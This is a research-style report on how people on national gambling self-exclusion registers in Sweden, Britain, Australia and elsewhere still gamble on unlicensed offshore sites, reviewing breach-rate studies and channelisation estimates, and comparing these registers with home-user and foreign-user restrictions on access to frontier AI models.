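# How offshore gambling sites get round national self-exclusion, and what this means for AI access controls

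## How gambling exclusion registers and AI access restrictions work

A self-exclusion register is a national list of people who have asked gambling companies to turn them away. After a person signs up once, every gambling company licensed in that country must check the list and refuse them. Sweden, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Australia all have such registers. People on these registers can still open accounts with unlicensed (offshore) operators, which usually operate from abroad and accept players from these countries.

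Governments and AI companies also bar some people from using frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and some of those people use them anyway. Gambling regulators have spent years measuring this kind of evasion and trying to stop it. Whether their experience applies to AI depends on how a restriction is designed, and above all on whether the government behind it has power over the user or over the supplier.

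### Licensing by the player's location

Most European countries that license online gambling base the requirement on where the player is, so a company with its office in Malta needs a Swedish licence to serve customers in Sweden. Sweden moved to this system in January 2019. Until then, a state monopoly had dominated the market, while foreign sites without Swedish permission advertised heavily (Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*). The new law let private companies, including foreign ones, enter the market if they took a licence and accepted its duties.

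In gambling, "offshore" therefore refers more to a company's licence than to its location. A company based outside Europe can still be licensed to operate in Britain, and Gamstop, the British self-exclusion register, has contract terms for such companies because it has to send them answers about customers.

Licensing also made a shared list possible. Older self-exclusion schemes covered one casino or one website at a time, so a gambler refused by one company could go to another. When a single authority licenses every legal company, it can require them all to use the same list as a condition of their licences.

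### One login, step by step

For example, a man in Sweden who joined Spelpaus, the Swedish self-exclusion register, a month ago might try to log in to a betting site where he has an old account. The site holds his personal identity number, which the Swedish state issues to residents. It sends that number to Spelpaus, together with an identification code and a password that the regulator gave the company along with its licence. Spelpaus returns either "excluded" or "not excluded". In this case the result is "excluded", so the site must refuse him.

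In Sweden, gambling licence holders must query the exclusion register when a player registers, every time a player logs in, and before they send anyone direct marketing, according to the regulator's impact assessment for a new rule on these checks (Spelinspektionen, 2025). For marketing, they can use a bulk channel to check up to 10,000 identity numbers at once. About 80 licence holders had to make these checks in May 2025.

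Spelpaus offers exclusions of 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, and nobody can end one early. The 12-month exclusion continues after the year is up until the person cancels it. Exclusions apply to physical venues as well as websites, but only for games where the operator must register its players.

The regulator, Spelinspektionen, can see how many checks each company has made, but for some time these records were misleading. Some companies sent every check through the same channel, so Spelinspektionen could not tell login checks from marketing checks. An inspection that ended in May 2025 also found licence holders within one corporate group sharing a single company's credentials, so the others appeared never to have checked anybody. Spelinspektionen had repeatedly told companies how to make the checks properly, without effect. Spelinspektionen (2026) made the instructions binding from 1 August 2026.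 Each licence holder must use its own credentials, even when a contractor makes the query, and the channel that matches the purpose of the check. Although these companies had licences they could lose, the regulator could not verify that they were checking until it had also specified how they must identify themselves.

British operators also refuse excluded people, but identifying them is less certain because Britain has no identity number like Sweden's. Gamstop instead matches people on their personal details. A person who signs up gives their name, date of birth and address, plus previous postcodes and any current or old email addresses and mobile numbers. Gamstop then verifies their identity, either with questions that only that person should be able to answer or by comparing a photograph of their face with an identity document. Operators send Gamstop their customers' details in hashed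 form, scrambled so that a computer can compare them without anyone reading them. They do this whenever a customer registers or logs in, and once a day for existing accounts.

Matching on personal details misses some excluded people and blocks some who are not excluded. Gamstop tells its users that the service works best when they keep their details up to date, and it keeps a record of people it has wrongly identified as excluded so that operators do not turn them away again. Matching on a Swedish identity number avoids most of these errors.

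People in Britain can exclude themselves through Gamstop for six months, one year or five years. When the period ends, the exclusion stays in force until the person asks Gamstop to remove it and waits at least 24 hours. For seven years after that, Gamstop still tells operators that the customer was once excluded, and they may choose to refuse the customer. According to Gamstop (2026), more than half of the people on the register have chosen five years.

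Neither system can identify the person at the keyboard. Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed 15 Swedish users of Spelpaus, some of whom had signed up to stop other people from gambling in their name. One woman, whose relative had a severe gambling problem, said it had helped every time the relative wanted to use the family's accounts. The register worked for her because it blocks an identity, whoever is using it. For the same reason, a register can't stop an excluded person from playing on somebody else's account.

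### The registers compared

Four other countries have national registers that work on the same principle.

| Country | Register | Started | What it covers | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | OASIS | 2021 in its present form | Casinos, licensed online gambling, sports betting and commercial gaming machines; not slow lotteries or some horse betting | A regional authority in Darmstadt, for the whole country |
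| Netherlands | Cruks | 2021 | Licensed online gambling, casinos and gaming-machine arcades | The gambling regulator, Kansspelautoriteit |
| Denmark | ROFUS | 2012 | Licensed online gambling and land-based casinos | The gambling regulator, Spillemyndigheden |
| Australia | BetStop | 2023 | Licensed online and telephone betting | A contractor, Dataworks Group, for the communications regulator |

The British register, Gamstop, is narrower than the German or the Swedish one. It covers online gambling, and since April 2024, according to the law firm Harris Hagan's *Reminder*, it has also covered bets by telephone, email and messaging services. People must join separate schemes for betting shops, casinos, arcades and bingo halls, so someone who is only on Gamstop can still bet in a shop. The casino scheme had 12,445 people on it in April 2026, according to the Gambling Commission's *Self Exclusion*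 (2026), a reply to a request for information.

BetStop, Australia's self-exclusion register, has no licensed online casinos to cover, because Australian law forbids companies to offer online casino games to Australians. Australians who play online slots are therefore already using sites that BetStop doesn't cover. The register applied to about 180 betting providers when the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, had it evaluated (ACMA, 2025).

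Gamstop had 614,738 people on it in July 2026. Spelpaus had just under 138,000 at the end of June, according to regulator figures reported by the trade site SoloAzar, and BetStop had 40,160 active exclusions on the same date, according to ACMA's *BetStop* statistics. That is roughly one person in 110 in the United Kingdom, one in 75 in Sweden and one in 700 in Australia. These differences are a poor guide to how many people in each country have a gambling problem. BetStop is the newest of the three, covers only betting, and lets people cancel early. Of the 65,430 people who had ever signed up for BetStop, 25,270 had completed their exclusion or ended it early. Some Swedes sign up for reasons other than wanting to stop gambling. One of Tjernberg's interviewees needed a year on Spelpaus to apply for debt relief.

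### Why a register cannot bind an operator without a licence

The duty to check the register is a condition of the licence. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Remote multi-operator SR code* requires licensees to participate in the national scheme. A company that fails to do so risks prosecution and a licence review, which can end in suspension, revocation or a fine. All of these penalties except prosecution depend on the company holding a licence. An offshore operator has no such licence, and a government would usually have to reach people and assets in another country to prosecute it.

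In Sweden, unlicensed sites also face a technical barrier, because a company can query Spelpaus only with the credentials that came with its licence. Their owners have little reason to check the register anyway, since the people on it are customers whom all their licensed competitors must refuse. Giving these sites access would also be unwise, because a company that ignores the rules could use the answers to find people with gambling problems and advertise to them.

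*Self-exclusion from gambling* (Kraus, Loy and colleagues, 2022) compared seven jurisdictions, including Finland and Massachusetts, and found that online self-exclusion in each applied only to providers licensed there. State monopolies have the same limit. Customers of Norway's two monopoly companies can exclude themselves with an electronic ID, but foreign sites account for about a third of all Norwegian gambling, according to an estimate the paper cites.

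The register blocks excluded players from the licensed market but not the unlicensed one, so those who still want to gamble can only do so there. In the player survey behind Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), being on Spelpaus, now or in the past, was among the main reasons people gave for gambling outside the licence system. Surveys of Swedish gamblers have found breach rates (the share of self-excluded people who gamble during their exclusion) of 25% to 49%. One of Tjernberg's interviewees complained that Spelpaus gives "a little bit of a false sense of security".

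A government can act against the offshore operators directly. Spelinspektionen's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, records 20 prohibition orders against illegal operators that year. But Riksrevisionen, the Swedish National Audit Office, judged that the regulator had limited practical means to act against illegal gambling, and attributed this partly to unclear wording in the gambling law.

### Three ways to restrict access to an AI model

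Most frontier models run on the servers of the company that made them. People use them through a website or an app, and other software uses them through an API, which carries a program's requests to the model and returns its answers. Either way, every request passes through that company, which can refuse it, much as a betting site can refuse a login. But anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider can refuse their requests.

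A provider has to work out who a user is before it can decide whether to refuse them. The cheapest method is geo-blocking, which refuses visitors whose internet address appears to be in a given country. A VPN weakens this method by routing a user's traffic through another place, which hides where the user is. An identity check, which the financial industry calls KYC ("know your customer"), goes further. The provider verifies who the customer is before or during the service, for instance from an official document.

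The rule a provider enforces in this way may be its own. The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where they offer their models and turn away customers elsewhere. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies controlled by owners in a barred country, wherever those companies are. These rules rest on the terms of service. The provider can tighten or relax them when it likes, and it usually closes the accounts of customers who break them.

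A government can also impose the rule through export controls, which are laws that forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or customers without permission. Providers that break these laws can face fines and criminal penalties. The US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. American export law can restrict access by nationality as well as location, because giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department also keeps a list, similar to an exclusion register, of foreign companies and institutions to which American firms may not send controlled items without a licence, and exporters have to check it. The department puts organisations on this list without their consent, whereas gamblers add themselves to Spelpaus.

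A government can also ban a model for its own population. Italy's data protection authority did this to ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks in response. When the same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, an argument that an offshore casino could also make.

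### Home-user and foreign-user restrictions

These arrangements fall into two types. A home-user restriction bars people inside a country from using a service, wherever it is supplied from. A foreign-user restriction bars people abroad, or foreign nationals, from using a service supplied from the restricting country. Gambling registers are home-user restrictions, as was Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Most limits on American frontier models are foreign-user restrictions, whether they come from the provider's own list of countries or from the Commerce Department.

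The difference determines whom a government can regulate. Sweden has authority over an excluded gambler's internet provider and bank and over the websites that advertise to him, but little over a casino on a Caribbean island. The United States can give orders to the company that runs an American AI model, but it has no authority over a barred user's bank or internet provider.

People also evade the two systems in different ways. An excluded gambler can move to a site that doesn't check the register, usually under his own name. A barred user who wants a particular American model can't get it from another supplier, so he, or someone acting for him, has to appear to be a permitted customer of the same company. The main problem in gambling is therefore suppliers who are glad to take excluded customers, whereas an AI company may be quite willing to refuse a barred user but unable to identify him.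 The exception is a user who will settle for an open-weight model, since he can change supplier as easily as the gambler does.

Some people face both restrictions. China does not allow foreign chatbots to serve its public without approval, and the main American providers do not offer their models there. Someone in Shanghai who uses an American model is therefore getting round both a home-user and a foreign-user restriction, and it is impossible to tell from a count of such users which of the two has failed.

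## How many excluded people still gamble

Self-exclusion registers don't record gambling on unlicensed sites, because those sites never check them. Researchers have instead asked excluded people whether they still gambled, or read what they told therapists. The rates they found range from 8% to 68%, mostly because the studies asked different groups of people and counted different things as gambling.

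### What Swedish gamblers reported

Anders Håkansson, a psychiatrist at Lund University, has co-written most of the Swedish studies. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) surveyed 997 members of an Ipsos web panel in May 2020, 17 months after Spelpaus opened. All had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Sixty-five had used Spelpaus at some point, and 25 of those (38%) said they had gambled during the exclusion. Another 38 people said they had not, and two preferred not to answer.

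Two years later, Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, put similar questions to 1,505 panel members. This time, anyone who had gambled at least once in the past year could take part. Of the 135 who had used Spelpaus, 133 answered whether they had gambled while excluded, and 65 of them (49%) had.

Both surveys asked about gambling of any kind, but Spelpaus doesn't cover lottery tickets from a shop or the small-stakes tables in some restaurants. An excluded person can therefore buy a scratch card without getting round the exclusion. In 2020, nine of the 25 had bought lottery tickets in person. In 2022, 21 people named lotteries and 12 named restaurant casinos. Some of them had also gambled in other ways, but the papers don't show how many had only bought tickets.

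Online casino play is better evidence that people are evading self-exclusion. Licensed online casinos turn excluded people away, so an excluded player has almost certainly used an unlicensed site or somebody else's account. Online casinos were named by 13 self-excluders in the 2020 survey (about 20%) and 40 in 2022 (about 30%). These are minimum figures for evasion, because they leave out anyone who only bet on sports with an unlicensed operator.

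The 2022 breakdown by type of gambling does not match the reported total of 65 people who gambled while excluded. Håkansson and Komzia report that the 40 online casino players were 82% of this group, but 40 is only 62% of 65. All seven percentages in the breakdown fit a total of 49 people. If only 49 people had gambled while excluded, the breach rate would be 37% instead of 49%.

Other numbers in the paper support the count of 65 people who breached. In the past year, 61 self-excluders had played online bingo, including 55% of those who breached and 34% of those who didn't. If 65 people breached and 68 didn't, those percentages give 59 bingo players, and the other two could be the two people who skipped the question about breaching. If 49 breached and 84 didn't, the percentages give at most 56, which is too few even with those two added. The headline rate therefore stands, and 16 of the 65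 probably never said what they had played. Depending on what those 16 did, between 62% and 86% of the people who breached had played at online casinos.

The rise from 38% to 49% is weak evidence that breaches became more common. The surveys included so few self-excluders that chance alone could move the 2020 rate by about 12 percentage points in either direction and the 2022 rate by 8 or 9, even if the panel were a random sample of gamblers. The surveys also asked whether people had ever gambled while excluded since Spelpaus began, and by 2022 they had had two more years in which to do it. Individual mistakes also matter, because each answer changes the 2020 rate by 1.5 percentage points. One person in 2020 had ticked the box for self-exclusion by accident, and the researchers found out only because the person said so in a free-text answer. Another believed they had excluded themselves from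 casino games but not from horse betting.

A larger problem is that both surveys covered only people who had gambled in the past year. Someone who joined Spelpaus in 2020 and never gambled again could not have appeared in the 2022 sample. Håkansson and Widinghoff acknowledge that people who had been excluded for a year were less likely to enter their survey. The published rates are therefore probably too high for Spelpaus users as a whole.

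The people who breached their self-exclusion also had more serious gambling problems. In 2022, 89% of them scored as moderate-risk or problem gamblers on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-question screening test, compared with 69% of the other self-excluders.

A third Swedish survey, *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden* (Månsson, Wall and colleagues, 2021), found a higher rate among even fewer people. It recruited gamblers through social media advertisements and the national gambling helpline, then questioned some of them again in late 2020. Of the self-excluded people who answered, 11 (61%) had gambled in the previous month. That percentage implies that only 18 answered, although 25 participants said they were on the register. The helpline and the advertisements, which Facebook showed to people interested in gambling, would have attracted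 people who were still gambling.

### What patients told a Swedish clinic

Håkansson and Åkesson (2022), in *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, reviewed the records of 85 people who sought treatment at a specialised gambling unit in southern Sweden between January and September 2021. Of the 74 whose records showed whether they had used Spelpaus, Sweden's national self-exclusion register, 60 had. Forty-one of those 60 (68%) had gambled while excluded, mostly on unlicensed websites.

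*Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* (Miles, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period of the Malmö unit's records, from January 2019 to August 2021. The 2021 patients appear in both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Of 114 patients who had self-excluded, 67 had gambled anyway, 38 said they had not, and the records of the other nine didn't show whether they had. The rate is 59% if those nine are counted as not having gambled, and 64% if they are left out. It showed no trend over the period.

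Miles and colleagues also recorded how the patients had gambled while excluded. Forty had used unregistered websites, 14 (about a quarter of those whose method was known) had used another person's identity, three had gambled in physical venues, and for ten the method was unknown. The 14 who used another person's identity may well have been playing on licensed sites, which check only the identity number, and closing every unlicensed site would not have stopped that kind of breach.

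Clinic records overrepresent people who kept gambling after self-excluding, because people who joined Spelpaus and stopped have little reason to seek treatment. In the Malmö records, 114 of the 120 patients whose status was known had already self-excluded.

### What British registrants reported

British researchers have surveyed both people on the register and people who gamble. Gamstop commissioned Ipsos to evaluate the service in 2024. Ipsos sent a questionnaire to 175,000 Gamstop users, received 4,651 replies, and interviewed 40 people at length. According to Gamstop's annual review for 2024, 75% of the respondents no longer gambled online and 8% had used unlicensed or illegal operators. Respondents who had used these operators were more likely than the others to be suffering harm from gambling at the time, and people aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to use them.

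The trade press reported this as a result for the whole scheme, as in SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025), but fewer than 3% of the people Ipsos contacted had answered. People who were pleased with Gamstop may have been more willing to reply than people who were gambling again. If 30% of those who didn't reply had used unlicensed sites, the rate for all 175,000 would be at least 29%, whatever the respondents said. Ipsos's sample is far larger than any of the Swedish ones, but its size doesn't correct for such a bias.

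If 75% had stopped gambling online, 25% had not, yet only 8% reported using unlicensed operators. Some of the remaining 17% may have ended their exclusion. By the end of 2024, 466,726 of the 532,484 people who had ever registered with Gamstop were still excluded. Others may have used a relative's account, or played on an unlicensed site without recognising it as one.

An earlier evaluation is even harder to compare because the reported figure combines people who stopped gambling with people who cut down only slightly. The consultancy Sonnet surveyed more than 3,300 Gamstop users in 2021, and SBC News' *GAMSTOP nets best outcomes in independent evaluation of self exclusion* (2021) reported that 82% had stopped or reduced their gambling.

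The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) reports a survey of 2,046 adults that the research company Yonder carried out for the Commission in December 2024. All of them had gambled online in the previous four weeks on something other than the National Lottery, and 223 had joined Gamstop at some time. Yonder asked these 223 whether Gamstop had entirely prevented them from using gambling websites with their own account. Fifty-two per cent said it had, 40% said they had found a way to gamble, and 8% did not know.

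Yonder surveyed only people who had gambled online in the past four weeks, which guaranteed a high rate and left out anyone who had joined Gamstop and no longer gambled online. About 3% of the 2,046 respondents, between 50 and 70 people, were on Gamstop at the time. Unless they had joined during those four weeks or used somebody else's account, they had all breached their exclusion. If they all reported this, they make up more than half of the roughly 90 people behind the 40% figure, and the rate among former members would be between 10% and 25%.

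The Commission treated this answer as a strong but not near-certain sign of illegal gambling, because it thought the wording might have confused people. Respondents also had trouble telling which sites were licensed. When Yonder asked people who said they had knowingly used an unlicensed site in the past four weeks to name one, only 13 of the 34 who answered named a site that was unlicensed. Conversely, 6% of those who denied ever intentionally using an illegal site had shown at least one sign of doing so in the previous four weeks.

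### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Excluded people who answered | How they came to be asked | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamstop (survey by Ipsos) | 4,651 | Replied to a survey of registered users | Using unlicensed operators | 8% |
| Håkansson and Widinghoff | 65 | Web panel, gambled online ten or more times in the past year | Any gambling while excluded | 38% |
| Gambling Commission | 223 | Gambled online in the past four weeks | Gambling online on their own account while excluded | 40% |
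| Håkansson and Komzia | 133 | Web panel, gambled at least once in the past year | Any gambling while excluded | 49% |
| Månsson and colleagues | 18 | Social media and a helpline | Any gambling in the previous month | 61% |
| Miles and colleagues | 105 | Patients at a clinic, 2019 to 2021 | Any gambling while excluded | 64% |
| Håkansson and Åkesson | 60 | Patients at a clinic, 2021 | Any gambling while excluded | 68% |

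The rates are higher in samples that include more people who still have gambling problems. Ipsos, the only one to survey registered users whether or not they still gambled, found the lowest rate. The surveys of active gamblers found 38% to 49%, and the clinic records show about two-thirds. The definitions also differ. The Swedish researchers counted buying a lottery ticket in a shop as gambling, while Ipsos's 8% covers only people who knew they had used an unlicensed operator and were willing to say so.

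Among everyone on a national register, the share who use unlicensed sites is probably above 8% and below the rates for active gamblers. The 8% is probably too low because it relies on a small group of volunteers recognising and admitting what they had done, and the rates for active gamblers are probably too high because those surveys left out the people for whom exclusion had worked best. The existing data can't narrow the range much further, and Sweden and Britain may have different rates.

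Estimates for older schemes, which covered one casino or a group of venues, vary just as widely. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite a review by Kotter and colleagues, which found that between 12% and 75% of people who had excluded themselves from a casino went on to gamble somewhere else. Because of this variation, we can't tell whether people on a national register are less likely to keep gambling than people in the local schemes were.

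### How many offshore customers are excluded

The share of excluded people who use offshore gambling sites is not the same as the share of those sites' customers who are excluded. In Britain, a charity and the operator of the self-exclusion register have argued with each other, with one citing the first figure and the other citing the second.

In 2025 Deal Me Out, a charity that works on gambling harm in Wales, surveyed 100 people who had used the black market and had experience of gambling addiction. Of these, 67% said they were using it to get round Gamstop. Gamstop replied in a bulletin to gambling operators, comparing the 67% with the 8% from its own evaluation by Ipsos and arguing that the evaluation's sample of more than 4,600 made it the better guide to the scale of the problem. But Ipsos had asked people on the register whether they used black-market sites, while Deal Me Out had asked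 black-market users whether they were avoiding the register.

Both figures could be right. The link between them is:

share of offshore customers who are excluded = (people on the register × share of them who go offshore) ÷ total offshore customers

This example uses invented totals for offshore customers. Suppose that 600,000 people are on a register, close to Gamstop's present total, and that 8% of them, or 48,000, use unlicensed sites. If those sites have 100,000 customers in the country, excluded people make up 48% of the total. If the sites have 500,000 customers, the share is less than 10%. It would be 67%, Deal Me Out's figure, if the sites had about 72,000 customers. Excluded people can therefore make up a large part of the offshore market even if only a small share of them use it, provided that the register is long and the market is small.

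Someone designing a register needs to know what share of the people on it get past it, while someone deciding whether to block unlicensed sites needs to know what share of those sites' customers are excluded. If half are, blocking mainly helps people who asked to be kept away from gambling, but if hardly any are, it mainly restricts people who never asked for that and may prefer the unlicensed sites for other reasons.

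Deal Me Out's 67% figure is a poor estimate for offshore customers in general because the charity surveyed only people with experience of addiction, who are much more likely than other gamblers to have joined Gamstop. Respondents also used the black market to bet larger sums and to avoid deposit limits (SBC News, 2025). The charity receives money from the regulated gambling industry (Focus Gaming News, *Alarming report warns UK gamblers turning to black market*).

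That interest matters because licensed companies often cite the black market to argue against new rules. *Gambling industry black market warnings about illegal gambling* (Newall and Jonsson, 2026) describes the claim that restrictions drive gamblers to illegal sites as common in the industry's lobbying in different countries, and argues that such warnings need critical examination. Industry funding is a reason to look at how the researchers chose their sample, though it doesn't make a figure wrong.

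AAP's *Self-excluded gamblers turn to illegal offshore sites* reports that half of the people in Australia who had used an offshore site were on BetStop, but gives no sample size. This figure also needs scrutiny because the consultancy H2 Gambling Capital produced it for Responsible Wagering Australia, which represents licensed betting companies. Those companies were then resisting calls to ban gambling advertising and curb inducements to bet, and they wanted stronger action against offshore competitors.

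The size of the register makes that figure hard to believe. By June 2026, 65,430 people had ever joined BetStop. Even if all of them had gambled offshore, they could be half of the customers only if there were no more than about 131,000 customers. H2 also put the offshore market at $3.9 billion a year, more than a third of all Australian gambling of the kind it measured. That would be about $30,000 for each of 131,000 customers. If only 40% of the people who had joined BetStop had gambled offshore, the average would be about $75,000. Offshore gambling could be concentrated in a small group of very heavy gamblers, but it seems more likely that H2's respondents were unusual, or that some were mistaken about being on the register.

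British figures that don't come from people with a history of addiction are much lower than 67%. In Yonder's survey, 117 people had used illegal sites in the previous four weeks, and 7% of them put avoiding Gamstop among their three main reasons for choosing a site. More of them (16%) wanted games not available in Britain, and 12% wanted to avoid gambling companies' bans or restrictions on them. Yonder asked about motives, so the 7% leaves out any excluded people whose main reasons were different.

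Bank records avoid some of the errors caused by poor memory and embarrassment. In October 2026 the Commission published a study of people who had agreed to share their bank data. *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports 3,426 payments to illegal operators. Among people who had paid illegal operators repeatedly, 91% had also used licensed ones, according to *UKGC Study* (2026), a trade-press report. A person on Gamstop can't use licensed online operators under their own name, so most of these people were probably not excluded for the whole period. Excluded people could still be among the 91% if they had visited betting shops, which Gamstop doesn't cover, or had joined the register partway through. Forty-five per cent of the repeat payers scored 8 or more on the severity index, the threshold for problem gambling.

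The size of the unlicensed market is disputed, as is the channelisation rate, the share of a country's gambling that takes place with licensed operators. Nobody can reliably turn a breach rate into a share of offshore customers until both figures are settled.

### What they would have done without the register

These studies all count people who gambled while excluded, but none measures how much the same people would have gambled without a register. A register's value depends on how much gambling it prevents. Suppose 49 of 100 registered people gamble during their exclusion. That 49% breach rate would mean the register had kept 41 people from gambling if 90 would otherwise have gambled, but only six if 55 would have.

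Comparing people before and after they register doesn't show how much of the change is due to self-exclusion. Ipsos's respondents reported much less damage to their finances, health and relationships since registering. But people tend to register at a low point, and users in Sonnet's evaluation named financial losses as the most important trigger. Some would have gambled less in the following months anyway, because they had run out of money or had already decided to stop.

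Ipsos followed the same people over time for the British support charity GamCare, in what SBC News (2023) describes as the first longitudinal study of self-exclusion schemes that cover many operators. Such a study can show whether a change lasts, but to show that the register caused it, researchers would also have to follow similar gamblers who had not joined.

GamCare, Gamstop and a maker of blocking software run a joint programme, Talk Ban Stop, which offers counselling and software alongside self-exclusion. GamCare's *Talk Ban Stop Evaluation Report* (2026) found that people reported the best results when they used support and tools together. About six in ten Gamstop users rely on the register alone, according to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*. Comparing them with users who combine it with other help would not isolate the effect of either, because people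 who seek several kinds of help may already be more determined to stop.

Breach rates also leave out how much people gamble. A man who placed one bet in a year of exclusion counts the same as one who played every night. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite work by McCormick and colleagues, who found that gamblers' scores on the severity index improved after a period of self-exclusion. Scores also improved, though by less, among people who had broken it. If that holds for national registers, some people who breach their exclusion gamble less than they did before, and counting them all as failures understates the register's effect.

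A fairer test would start with people who are thinking of joining. For instance, a helpline could personally invite a random half of its callers to register and leave the others to find the register themselves. Researchers could then compare the two groups' bank records, including payments to unlicensed sites. Håkansson and Komzia called in 2023 for studies of how self-exclusion affects gambling and mental health. No study has yet measured this by comparing people who joined a national register with a similar group who did not.

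## How much gambling takes place on unlicensed sites

Regulators usually gauge the size of the unlicensed market by the channelisation rate, which is the share of players, money or visits to gambling websites that goes to the licensed market. In Sweden, these three measures differ by as much as 21 percentage points for the same year.

### Players, money and visits

*Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025), by the Swedish Gambling Authority (Spelinspektionen), covers the part of the market that is open to competition, almost all of it betting and online casino games. About 96% of gamblers in that market used licensed operators, which received 85% of the money gamblers lost (stakes minus winnings) and 75% of the website visits.

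A few heavy gamblers can produce the gap between the first two figures. Suppose 96 of 100 gamblers use licensed operators and lose 100 kronor each, or 9,600 in total. The other four use unlicensed operators, where three lose 100 kronor each and one loses 1,400, or 1,700 in total. Licensed operators then have 96% of the gamblers but 85% of the money, and the one heavy gambler accounts for the whole difference.

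The 85% is the average of two estimates. One comes from a survey of 5,767 adults in May and June 2025, of whom 1,375 had gambled on the competitive market. These gamblers reported where they last gambled and how much they bet, and 88% of the money went to licensed operators. When people said they had used an unlicensed site but named a licensed one, the regulator corrected the answer.

The other estimate of the licensed share, 82%, starts from visits to licensed sites and to 2,032 unlicensed ones that the regulator had identified. Visits alone understate licensed gambling, because licensed operators earn 38% of their turnover through apps, and the main app stores don't carry unlicensed gambling apps. The regulator therefore converts visits into money, assuming that a visit is worth the same on either kind of site. In rounded figures, 75 of every 100 visits go to licensed sites. If licensed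 operators earn 100, then 38 comes from apps and 62 from those 75 visits. The 25 unlicensed visits are then worth about 21, so the licensed share is 100 out of 121, or 83%, close to the published figure.

These figures leave out skin betting, in which people gamble with tradable items from video games. Skin-betting sites received 43% of all visits to unlicensed sites, and including them would cut the licensed share of visits from 75% to 63%. The regulator excludes them because people also use these sites to trade items and read news, so it's hard to tell which visits were for gambling.

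Licensed operators' share of the money also varies by product. It was 92% to 96% in betting but only 72% to 82% in online casino games, depending on the method.

Much of the unlicensed gambling is legal. In a separate report, the Swedish Gambling Authority (2025) estimated that about two-thirds of it takes place on sites that do not target Sweden under the Gambling Act, for instance because they have no Swedish text and do not accept kronor. If the same share applies to spending, only about 5% of Swedish gambling spending goes to operators that the regulator can prohibit.

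### Why the Swedish rate is probably too high

The survey records how much people bet on one occasion, and traffic data reflect how often people visit, but neither method covers both.

The regulator's own survey suggests that turnover per visit is higher on unlicensed sites than on licensed ones, although the regulator says it has found no evidence of a difference. If the 4% of gamblers who used unlicensed sites on their most recent occasion placed 12% of the money, they bet on average about 3.3 times as much as everyone else. The survey's margin of error for the licensed sites' share of the money is 79% to 95%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.

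If people on unlicensed sites bet more each time, the traffic estimate of the licensed share is too high, and if they also gamble more often, so is the survey estimate. Averaging the two would not correct this. In the example above, multiplying the 21 by 3.3 gives about 68, which lowers the licensed share to 60%. This figure is rough because it rests on the last bets of about 60 people and treats every website visit as a gambling occasion. Even so, the true share is more likely to be below 85% than above it.

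### The British traffic study

The British Gambling Commission tracks how much time people spend on unlicensed sites. Its staff run web searches based on known reasons for using such sites, including avoiding self-exclusion or identity checks. They collect the gambling sites that appear in the results and on the pages of affiliates, which are websites or people paid to send players to gambling sites. They then remove licensed sites and those that block users in Britain. The analytics company Similarweb estimates the number and length of visits to the rest.

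The Commission multiplies the number of visits by their average length and adds an allowance for VPN traffic. For May 2024, 36 million visits of about six minutes each came to 216 million minutes, or 293 million with the allowance.

The Gambling Commission found that people in Britain visited about 1,000 different unlicensed sites between May 2024 and July 2025, with no overall rise in use. Estimated time on these sites peaked at 306 million minutes in January 2025. In July 2025 it was 152 million minutes, slightly above the 144 million of a year earlier but just over half the May 2024 figure, so the trend depends on which months are compared. The margins of error are also wide (135 million to 574 million minutes for May 2024), so the estimates can show only large changes.

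The number of unlicensed sites that the Commission found in a month rose from 364 to 535 over the period, partly because it added searches for cryptocurrency casinos in December 2024. A wider search would tend to raise the Commission's total for gambling on these sites, so the fact that this total did not rise is slightly stronger evidence against growth than it looks. But the method misses gambling inside apps and messaging services, so it would not detect any growth there.

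Tim Livesley, who runs the Commission's data team, extended the series to February 2026. In *Illegal gambling* (2026), he reported no sustained growth and noted that the rise of autumn 2024 had not recurred in autumn 2025. SBC News (2026) saw a slight increase from November 2025 to February 2026 in the same charts.

### What VPN use hides

The British figures miss most visits made through a VPN. To correct for this, the Commission used an April 2024 survey that included 127 people who said they used unlicensed sites. Of these, 26% had a VPN that was always on or that they always used for gambling. If the traffic data cover only the other 74%, the true total is about 35% higher. Because the sample was so small, the Commission gave a range of 24% to 51% for this increase. A French survey of more than 11,000 adults in 2023 found that 35% of illegal online gamblers used a VPN to reach the sites,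 which would imply an increase of 54%.

In July 2025, age checks under the Online Safety Act took effect in Britain, and many people got VPNs to avoid them. According to Livesley, data from the communications regulator Ofcom showed a sharp jump in VPN use, which then settled at about 40% above its earlier level. A fixed uplift for hidden gamblers would miss this change. If the share of unlicensed gamblers who are hidden also rose by 40%, from 26% to 36%, the correct uplift would be 57%, and use could rise by 16% while the trend line stayed flat.

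Livesley recalculated the trend under two scenarios for higher VPN use, and the Gambling Commission concluded in May 2026 that neither VPN use nor seasonal variation pointed to persistent growth. The scenarios assume that unlicensed gamblers took up VPNs at the same pace as the whole population, but nobody knows whether they did. Still, there is a limit to how much VPNs could hide. For use of unlicensed sites to double while visible traffic stayed flat, the share hidden by VPNs would have to rise from 26% to 63%.

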